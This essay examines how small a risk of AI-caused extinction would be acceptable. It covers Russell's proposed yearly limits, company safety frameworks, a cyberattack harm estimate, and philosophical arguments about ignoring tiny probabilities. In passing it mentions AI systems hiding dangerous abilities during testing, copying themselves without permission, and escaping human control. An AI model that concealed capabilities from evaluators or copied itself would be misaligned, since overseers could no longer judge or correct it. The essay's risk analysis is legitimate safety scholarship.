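Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley who co-wrote the standard AI textbook, has suggested a numerical limit on the risk of extinction from AI. In an interview with Whitworth (2025), *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don’t understand the risks*, he took one in ten million per year as the acceptable chance of a nuclear meltdown. Because extinction is worse, he put its acceptable chance at between one in 100 million and one in a billion, presumably also per year.

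Russell's looser limit of one in 100 million per year adds up to about 0.7 in a million over 70 years, so for one person it is close to the FDA's limit for cancer. His stricter limit is ten times lower.

The two differ more when we consider everyone together. With about eight billion people alive, an extinction risk of one in 100 million per year means 80 expected deaths a year, but either nobody dies or everybody does. Regulators often set separate limits for accidents that kill many people at once. Swiss regulators, for example, do not accept a yearly probability above one in a billion for an accident that kills 1,000 people at a fixed installation or in a tunnel. Russell's limit for extinction is no stricter. The comparison is rough, because the Swiss limit presumably applies to each site, but it suggests that his limit is lenient. If a meltdown killed 1,000 people, extinction would kill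 eight million times as many, yet Russell made the acceptable probability only ten to 100 times lower.

Russell added that "our AI systems are 100,000 to a million times too dangerous to allow." Both ends of that range imply a yearly extinction risk of about one in 1,000. The interview quotes higher figures from technology executives, including 10% from Google's Sundar Pichai and 25% from Anthropic's Dario Amodei, but these are for catastrophic harm over no stated period. A 10% risk spread evenly over a century is about one in 1,000 per year, which matches Russell's claim.

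The excess over Russell's limit is larger if the risk is spread over a shorter period. Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* reported an Anthropic safety researcher's estimate for the next ten years. That is about 1% per year, or one million to ten million times Russell's limit, so his multiple is, if anything, too low for someone who accepts such estimates. But these estimates are opinions about what future systems might do, not measurements of present ones. Russell thought that AI able to match people at everything would need new breakthroughs. In January 2026 he told the German business newspaper Handelsblatt (2026) that he saw about a 25% chance that these would come before the investment bubble burst.

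In the same interview he said that the acceptable level of risk for human extinction would presumably be "zero". This is hard to reconcile with his earlier numbers, although he may have meant those as the highest that anyone could defend.

### What AI companies have committed to

At a summit in Seoul in 2024, 16 companies promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable without adequate safeguards. They could define these thresholds by capabilities, risk estimates or other factors. Twelve companies had published safety frameworks by December 2025, when the non-profit SaferAI assessed them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored each framework against 65 criteria. Anthropic's scored highest, at 34%, and the median was 18%.

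Every company scored below 25% on defining its risk tolerance, meaning the most risk it will accept. Meta scored highest, at 22%. Some companies described the harm they wanted to prevent quite precisely. xAI referred to more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage, and OpenAI to thousands of deaths or grave injuries or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. But no company said how likely such an event would have to be to count as unacceptable. None documented how it chose its tolerance, and they sought almost no outside or public advice on it. Menkes and Frey's question about who has the authority to choose a number for everyone therefore applies here too.

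The scores cover what companies have written down, which may differ from what they do. The criteria came from earlier work led by Siméon Campos, who co-wrote the study. Someone who thinks probabilities of AI disasters are meaningless would not mark a company down for leaving them out, but the absence of a stated probability does not depend on the scoring.

The law does not yet require a numerical limit. Under the EU's AI Act, developers of the most powerful general-purpose models can show that they comply by signing a Code of Practice, and must then send their frameworks to the EU's AI Office. The Code calls for measurable tiers of risk, which a company defines by what its models can do. Adding risk estimates is optional. California can fine a company up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework. This may discourage companies from publishing a number, because it is easier to catch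 a company breaking a precise promise than a vague one.

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball et al., July 2026) compared how three leading companies described their limits for cyberattacks. Google DeepMind's framework came closest to a risk threshold because it referred to "additional expected harm at severe scale", but it did not specify how much harm. OpenAI's framework listed capabilities, such as carrying out a whole attack on a reasonably well-defended target without human help. Anthropic had earlier written that the right threshold was unclear. In February it dropped cyberattacks from its policy's thresholds, though it continued to test for the danger.

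*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) reviews the whole risk management process, including setting criteria, estimating likelihood and deciding what risk is acceptable. It concludes that the field lacks a stable scientific consensus and that some AI safety practices may undermine established methods. Most existing AI standards also predate general-purpose models and were meant for narrower systems.

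### An attempt to calculate the risk of cyberattacks

Anterola and colleagues also tried to turn the companies' different thresholds into a common measure. For each type of attack, they multiply the number of attempts per year by the chance of success and by the average harm from a success:

expected harm = N × P × h

They then compare the expected harm with and without AI. Suppose criminals make 1,000 attempts a year, 2% succeed, and each success costs $1 million. The expected harm is $20 million a year. If AI doubles the number of attempts and raises the success rate to 3%, expected harm rises to $60 million, so AI has added $40 million.

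For the real calculation, they began with an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, though the true figure could plausibly be from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Their evidence about AI came from a test in which a model must complete a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. No model released before 2026 had completed it. In 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did so in two of ten attempts, and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in six of ten.

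They compared the added harm with $1 billion, a figure California law uses to define a catastrophic risk. To keep the added harm below that, a company would have to reduce criminals' effective access to about 1.5% of what they would have if the model were open to the public. This implies that public access would add roughly $67 billion of harm a year.

That number is very uncertain because the authors chose many of the inputs themselves for illustration, including how much each kind of restricted access reduces harm. It is also a yearly total, while the legal figure refers to a single incident. The authors present the calculation as a first pass that others can improve with data from real attacks and audits of safeguards.

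Their proposed threshold would require a company to add safeguards once a model's rate of completing the whole simulated attack, under fixed test conditions, was distinguishable from zero. This rule does not depend on the calculation, and they write that it would stand even if the dollar estimates changed. It fits the advice to rely mainly on capability thresholds, but it also means that the most detailed numerical work discussed here ends in a limit that can be defended without a risk estimate.

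They made less progress on other dangers. For biological weapons, they found too little evidence to support a number. For AI that automates AI research, they proposed watching for a sudden acceleration in progress instead of estimating harm. They did not estimate the risk of losing control of AI, although this is the main danger Russell's limit is about.

### How far the comparison with cancer holds

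Cancer estimates also depend on judgment, but they begin with tumours counted in animals. Nobody has observed an AI catastrophe, and the harm from a model depends on what people do with it and how others respond as well as on its capability, so capability does not work like a dose. Stelling and colleagues add that an AI system, unlike a chemical, might conceal dangerous abilities during testing.

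The upper limits that regulators use for cancer risks work less well when opinions differ as much as they do about AI. Russell told Handelsblatt that Emmett Shear, who was briefly OpenAI's chief executive, put the risk of extinction between 5% and 50%. Even the lower figure, spread over a century, is tens of thousands of times Russell's looser limit. A regulator who used such estimates would have to ban the systems in question, but there is little else to base a decision on.

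Waiting for evidence would not help either. It would take about 460 million years without an extinction to show that a constant yearly risk is below Russell's looser limit, by the same arithmetic that led Mantel and Bryan to 460 million mice. Aircraft makers also work with very small probabilities, but they can test parts separately and learn from fleets that fly millions of hours.

People who build quantitative risk models can reply that they do not need to observe a catastrophe to estimate its risk. They break it into steps, estimate each one, and replace their guesses as tests and smaller incidents supply better data. Writing the assumptions down also lets other people challenge them. This reply is convincing for cyberattacks, which happen every day, but much weaker for extinction, because an assessor might leave out the most important path, and even many minor incidents might not reveal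 it.

Russell prefers a different kind of rule. He told Handelsblatt that "safe" is easy to define for an aeroplane, which should not touch the ground unless the pilot wants it to, but hard to define for a technology with countless uses. He would instead ban certain behaviour outright, such as an AI system copying itself without permission, posing as a human, or advising terrorists on biological weapons. Like the Delaney Clause, which he did not mention, his rules make no exception for tiny risks. They would also run into the problem the FDA had with "no residue" in meat. A developer can show that a model never broke a rule in a million tests, but not that it never will, so a regulator would still have to decide how much testing is enough.

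## Is any probability of extinction small enough to ignore?

The usual way to choose between risky options is to pick the one with the highest expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. Kosonen (2025), in *Expected Value Fanaticism*, compares a charity that is certain to save one life with another that has a 1% chance of saving 1,000. The second saves ten lives in expectation, so a donor who maximises expected value chooses it, even though it will probably save nobody.

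Many people accept that choice but object when the probabilities get much smaller. A charity with one chance in 10^26 of saving 10^27 lives also saves ten lives in expectation, so the same donor would let someone die to take that chance. Philosophers call this willingness to give up a guaranteed good for a tiny chance of an enormous one "fanaticism".

Smith (2022), in *Decision Theory and De Minimis Risk*, shows how a criminal could exploit someone who takes every probability into account, however small. In his example, a stranger demands Smith's wallet and threatens to order a nuclear strike if he refuses. Smith doesn't believe the threat but can't rule it out. If there is a one-in-a-billion chance that the threat is real, and the strike would kill several billion people, then keeping the wallet leads to several expected deaths. If Smith decides that the chance is lower, the stranger can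 threaten something worse. This is a version of Pascal's mugging, named after Blaise Pascal's argument that an infinite reward in heaven makes belief in God a good bet.

### Ignoring small probabilities

One way to keep the wallet is to use the de minimis principle as a decision rule. A person picks a de minimis level, ignores every outcome less likely than that, scales up the remaining probabilities so they add up to one, and calculates expected value as usual. Monton (2019) defends a rule of this kind in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* and would apply it however high the stakes are.

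Monton also relies on the St Petersburg game, in which someone tosses a coin until it lands heads. The prize is $2 if heads comes up on the first toss, $4 on the second, $8 on the third, and so on. Each possible ending adds $1 to the expected value, and there are infinitely many possible endings, so the expected value is infinite. A person who cared only about expected money would give up everything they own to play, and would have a 50% chance of getting $2 back. Monton concludes that people who follow expected value will sometimes needlessly end up "poor and on death's door". With a de minimis level of one in a million, only endings within the first 19 tosses count, so the game is worth about $19.

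Smith defends ignoring small risks by appealing to ordinary behaviour. Many people would refuse to kill someone to prevent any number of mild headaches, but would drive to a pharmacy to cure a friend's headache, even though they might kill someone on the way. These attitudes are hard to reconcile in an expected value calculation. If every headache counts equally, a death has to be infinitely bad to outweigh any number of them, and then even a tiny chance of causing one rules out the drive. People can consistently hold both attitudes if they are allowed to ignore the chance of a fatal crash.

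However, a cutoff also has strange results. Beckstead and Thomas, in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, describe a devil who visits someone with a year to live. He offers a 99.9% chance of living ten years instead, with immediate death otherwise. He then offers 100 years for another 0.1% cut in the chance of survival, and keeps making such offers. Each trade looks good, but after 50,000 of them the person has less than one chance in 10^21 of living. Someone with a de minimis level of one in a million would refuse the 13,809th trade, although it is just as attractive as the one before. By then their chance of survival would already be about one in a million, so the cutoff would have done little to protect them.

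### Objections to a cutoff

In *Against the De Minimis Principle*, Lundgren and Stefánsson (2020) repeat the philosopher Martin Peterson's question of why anyone should ignore a risk of one in a million but not one of 1.00001 in a million. Peterson answered that the limit is vague, but that a lifetime risk of one in a trillion is clearly below it. Lundgren and Stefánsson reply that no number is low enough in every setting. If 10^20 people each faced a one-in-a-trillion risk of death, about 100 million would die. An arbitrary limit is more awkward in a theory of rational choice than in regulation, because a trivial difference in probability could decide whether a person should accept an enormous risk.

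A more serious problem is that the result can depend on how someone describes the outcomes. In Smith's example, one house in 10,000 has asbestos in its walls. Half of these houses have blue asbestos and half have brown, which is equally dangerous. A homeowner who wants to drill into a wall has a de minimis level of one in 15,000. If she counts asbestos as one outcome, its probability is above that level and she has to consider it. But if she counts the two colours separately, each has a probability of one in 20,000 and she can ignore both. She could keep dividing the outcomes by the exact composition of the dust until every one fell below her level, leaving none to include in her calculation.

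Someone who thinks AI has a one-in-1,000 chance of killing everyone could use the same trick to ignore that risk, by splitting it into 10,000 equally likely scenarios, each with a probability of one in ten million.

In the interview *Longtermism and Tiny Probabilities*, Kosonen discusses a fix called tail discounting. A person ranks the outcomes from worst to best and ignores only the extreme ends of the ranking, where the combined probability is below the de minimis level. Blue and brown asbestos are equally bad, so they share a place in the ranking and the homeowner can't treat them as separate risks.

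But people who discount this way can pay for something they could have had for free. Suppose someone ignores probabilities below a de minimis level of one in a million. If a coin lands heads, they can choose between $10 and a one-in-800,000 chance of $1 billion. After heads, they would take the gamble. Before the toss, the overall chance of winning the $1 billion is only one in 1.6 million, so they ignore it and would rather end up with the $10. They would therefore pay $1 in advance to stop themselves from gambling, even though they could choose the $10 after heads for free. Kosonen shows that people who accept fanaticism can have a similar problem in games like St Petersburg, so this objection doesn't clearly favour either side.

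Lundgren and Stefánsson's main argument is that ignored risks can add up. Suppose a chemical gives each person exposed a one-in-a-million chance of dying, and 10,000 towns of 1,000 people each decide whether to allow it. Each town expects 0.001 deaths, so it ignores the risk and allows the chemical. Across all the towns, the expected number of deaths is ten, and at least one death is almost certain. The towns could avoid this by considering everyone exposed, now and in future, along with every other chemical that people might introduce. But nobody has the information to do that, and a rule that required it would no longer save any effort. Terje Aven and a colleague, Seif, have defended the de minimis principle as useful in practice, and *Can a knowledge threshold save the de minimis principle?* (Stefánsson and Lundgren, 2022) responds to them.

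Lundgren and Stefánsson also object to ignoring small risks completely. Two playground paints might be identical except that one could cause cancer in children with a very rare condition. If that risk is below the de minimis level, the principle implies that the paints are equally good, though the safer one is better. This objection is easier to meet, because a person can ignore tiny risks at first and then use them to break ties.

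### Ignoring the abnormal instead of the improbable

Smith thinks that people are right to ignore some risks but that probability is the wrong test. Suppose he could get the painkillers by entering an innocent person in a lottery in which one ticket means death. Most people would refuse, even if the lottery was less likely to kill someone than the drive to the pharmacy. A probability cutoff cannot account for this, because any cutoff that let them ignore the risk of a death on the road would also let them ignore the smaller risk from the lottery.

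Smith's explanation is that a fatal crash would require something to go wrong, such as the brakes failing, whereas the marked ticket could come up without anything going wrong. He calls an outcome abnormal if, given the evidence, it would need a special explanation. His theory lets people ignore outcomes that are abnormal enough and has them weigh the rest by probability.

This also solves the asbestos problem. Smith gives each outcome a whole number for its abnormality, starting at zero for the most normal. To explain why "blue or brown asbestos" came out of the wall, someone only has to explain one of the two. The combined outcome is therefore only as abnormal as the more normal colour, and the homeowner can't justify ignoring the danger by splitting it into separate colours.

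But Smith's theory has trouble with small risks that add up to a large one, because abnormality doesn't add up the way probability does. Smith describes a damaged building whose roof will fall if any one of 20 supports fails. Engineers have tested every support, so a failure would be abnormal. If each support has an independent 1% chance of failing, the roof has an 18% chance of falling. Yet under the theory, someone who may ignore the failure of each support may also ignore the collapse. Smith leaves this problem open, and it seems serious for anyone who wants to apply his theory to public safety.

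Smith tries to answer other objections from Lundgren and Stefánsson in *In Defence of Normic De Minimis Expected Utility Theory*. They argued that his theory lets people ignore illnesses that are cheap to treat, such as early Lyme disease, which may have no symptoms. Smith replies that abnormality depends on the evidence. A tick bite or a rash would make the disease less abnormal, and someone with neither seems entitled to ignore it when booking a holiday. Lundgren and Stefánsson also worried about severe dangers such as high levels of radon, a radioactive gas, in building materials. In Smith's view, a high level isn't abnormal just because the average is low, but it would be abnormal if the materials had passed a thorough test.

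Smith accepts that his theory sometimes lets people ignore even the most extreme outcomes, and thinks it should. Suppose the route to one of two grocery shops passes some diplomatic buildings. A driver who goes that way is very slightly more likely to hit a diplomat's car, disrupt urgent peace talks and so cause a nuclear war. If the driver had to consider this risk, it could outweigh the differences in price and distance. Smith's theory permits people to ignore such possibilities but does not require it, so they may still follow ordinary expected value. This freedom suits a shopper better than a government, because two officials with the same evidence could make opposite decisions and both count as rational.

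Kaczmarek, in *Waging War on Pascal's Mugger*, proposes a similar test. He would let people ignore an outcome if it could happen only under theories of the world that they scarcely believe. He would ignore a stranger who offers to save a quadrillion people by magic in exchange for his pocket change. But he would pay a warlord who promises to release medicine for millions of children if it snows in Los Angeles at dawn a week from now. Both payoffs are very unlikely, but only the first would force him to abandon his understanding of how the world works.

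People who apply these tests to AI will disagree about what is abnormal rather than about a number. If AI killed everyone, someone who sees it as ordinary software would want a long explanation. Someone who expects companies to build systems that outwit people, and doubts that anyone can control them, might think our survival needs explaining. Kaczmarek's test seems harder for a sceptic to meet, because they would have to find every theory on which AI could cause extinction almost unbelievable.

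### Scattered deaths and extinction

Even someone who accepts a cutoff for cancer can't simply reuse it for extinction. If eight billion people each face a separate one-in-a-million risk of fatal cancer, we should expect about 8,000 deaths, and the actual number would almost certainly be between 7,600 and 8,400. A one-in-a-million chance of extinction also means 8,000 expected deaths, but, as with Russell's limit, the actual number would be either zero or eight billion.

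The individual risk is the same in both cases, so a de minimis level based only on individual risk treats them alike. Milvy's formula, which sets a lower level for larger populations, gives about one in six million for eight billion people. But he based it on decisions about scattered cancers. If a rule about those turns out to be too loose, doctors can treat patients and officials can tighten the rule, while nobody can correct a mistake that causes extinction.

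Extinction also prevents future generations from existing. If eight billion people would otherwise be born in each of the next 1,000 centuries, a one-in-a-million chance of extinction means an expected loss of eight million future lives, 1,000 times the expected deaths among people alive now. Some people don't count these as losses, because people who are never born can't be harmed. Someone who leaves them out still has to decide whether everyone dying at once is worse than the same expected number of scattered deaths.

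Longtermists, who believe that the far future matters most morally, do count future lives. Their case can look like a Pascal's mugging because it multiplies a small chance of affecting the future by an enormous number of people. Kosonen (2023), in *Tiny probabilities and the value of the far future*, argues that longtermism survives even if we discount very small probabilities to zero. Among other arguments, she rejects the claim that the risks of extinction are low enough to ignore. Whether the risk from AI is that low depends on the estimates.

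### Is the AI risk tiny?

James Broughel, an economist at the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, complains that advocates of AI regulation use existential risk "as a sledgehammer to shut down any debate". In *Rules for Robots*, he calls this Pascal's mugging, because a small chance of saving humanity seems to justify almost any cost. He would set aside the cost-benefit calculation and require advocates to provide evidence that the problem exists and that their solution would work. He also warns that caution can cause deaths. By some estimates, regulation delayed golden rice, a crop engineered to prevent vitamin A deficiency, by as much as ten years.

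Broughel accepts strict precautionary rules when a harm is fairly likely, devastating and irreversible, and gives the example of software that would make dangerous pathogens easy to produce. He therefore disagrees with people who fear extinction largely about how likely it is. His demand for evidence is reasonable for most harms, but a regulator who insisted on direct proof would never act to prevent extinction.

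In *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager*, the writer Ozy Brennan reports asking people working in AI safety how likely humanity is to go extinct in the next decade. They gave answers such as 10%, 20% or 50%, and sometimes 99%. None said the chance was one in a sextillion but still worth worrying about because the future is so large. Brennan agrees that people reason badly about chances that small. If they took them into account, they would also have to consider whether delaying a stranger's journey home might lead to the birth of a genius. Brennan contrasts this with 10% risks, which people think about all the time.

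Brennan points out that the answers come from a self-selected group, since people who conclude that AI will merely automate programming tend to find other work. Brennan's own guess is about 1%, which would mean 80 million expected deaths. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, superforecasters, who have strong records of predicting events, gave a median of 0.38% for extinction from AI by 2100, while AI specialists gave 3%. Both figures predate ChatGPT, so they are poor evidence of what forecasters think now. Even so, the lower figure is 3,800 times one in a million.

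A sceptic can reply that these numbers are too unreliable to compare in this way. Brennan offers 1% only as what someone might say with a gun to their head, and a forecaster who thinks extinction is impossible may still hesitate to write zero. These are good reasons to distrust any particular estimate, but they don't show that the true risk is below one in a million. To dismiss AI risk as a Pascal's mugging, a sceptic would need to be extremely confident that the people who give higher estimates are wrong.

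Even a one-in-a-million risk may deserve attention. *Some thoughts on fanaticism* cites the philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, who note that cycling 35 miles or driving 500 miles carries about that chance of death, and nobody considers it fanatical to wear a helmet or a seatbelt. In *Tiny probabilities of vast utilities*, Kokotajlo (2018) argues that it is hard to find a rule that dismisses mainstream longtermist projects without also dismissing seatbelts, voting and safer nuclear reactors. He does not think this justifies prioritizing extinction prevention when the chance of success is one in a quadrillion.

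The seatbelt example is weaker than it looks, because people wear seatbelts on every trip. Someone who drives 10,000 miles a year for 50 years has about a one-in-1,000 chance of dying on the road, and wearing a seatbelt takes almost no effort. Asteroids are a closer comparison. Astronomers search for ones that could destroy civilisation, and few people call the search a waste of money, although the chance of such an impact is roughly one in a million per century or less.

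### The chance of making a difference

Brennan's reply is incomplete, because a mugging can involve a danger that is quite likely. Suppose everyone agrees that there is a 50% chance of nuclear war, and a stranger says he can prevent it if you give him your wallet. Your decision should depend on the probability that paying makes a difference, and it almost certainly won't. A reader of Brennan's essay who works in AI safety similarly argued that a typical person may have only a vanishingly small influence on the risk of extinction, even if that risk is substantial.

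This matters more for individuals than for governments. Suppose the risk of extinction from AI is 1% and a set of safety rules would cut it by a tenth. The rules would then have a one-in-1,000 chance of preventing extinction, which would save eight million lives in expectation even if we count only people alive now. If 10,000 people contribute equally to getting the rules adopted, each is responsible for about one chance in ten million, or 800 expected lives. If each of them applied a de minimis level of one in a million, none of them would contribute. This is the same problem as Lundgren and Stefánsson's problem of the towns, and it suggests that we should judge the whole effort before asking whether one person's share is too small.

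But the effort could also make extinction more likely. Broughel warns that a pause in AI development might give rogue states or terrorists an advantage. If a pause were as likely to cause extinction as to prevent it, it would have no expected benefit, however high the risk was to begin with. Supporters of a pause therefore have to show that it is more likely to help than to harm, which they can't do by pointing to the size of the risk.
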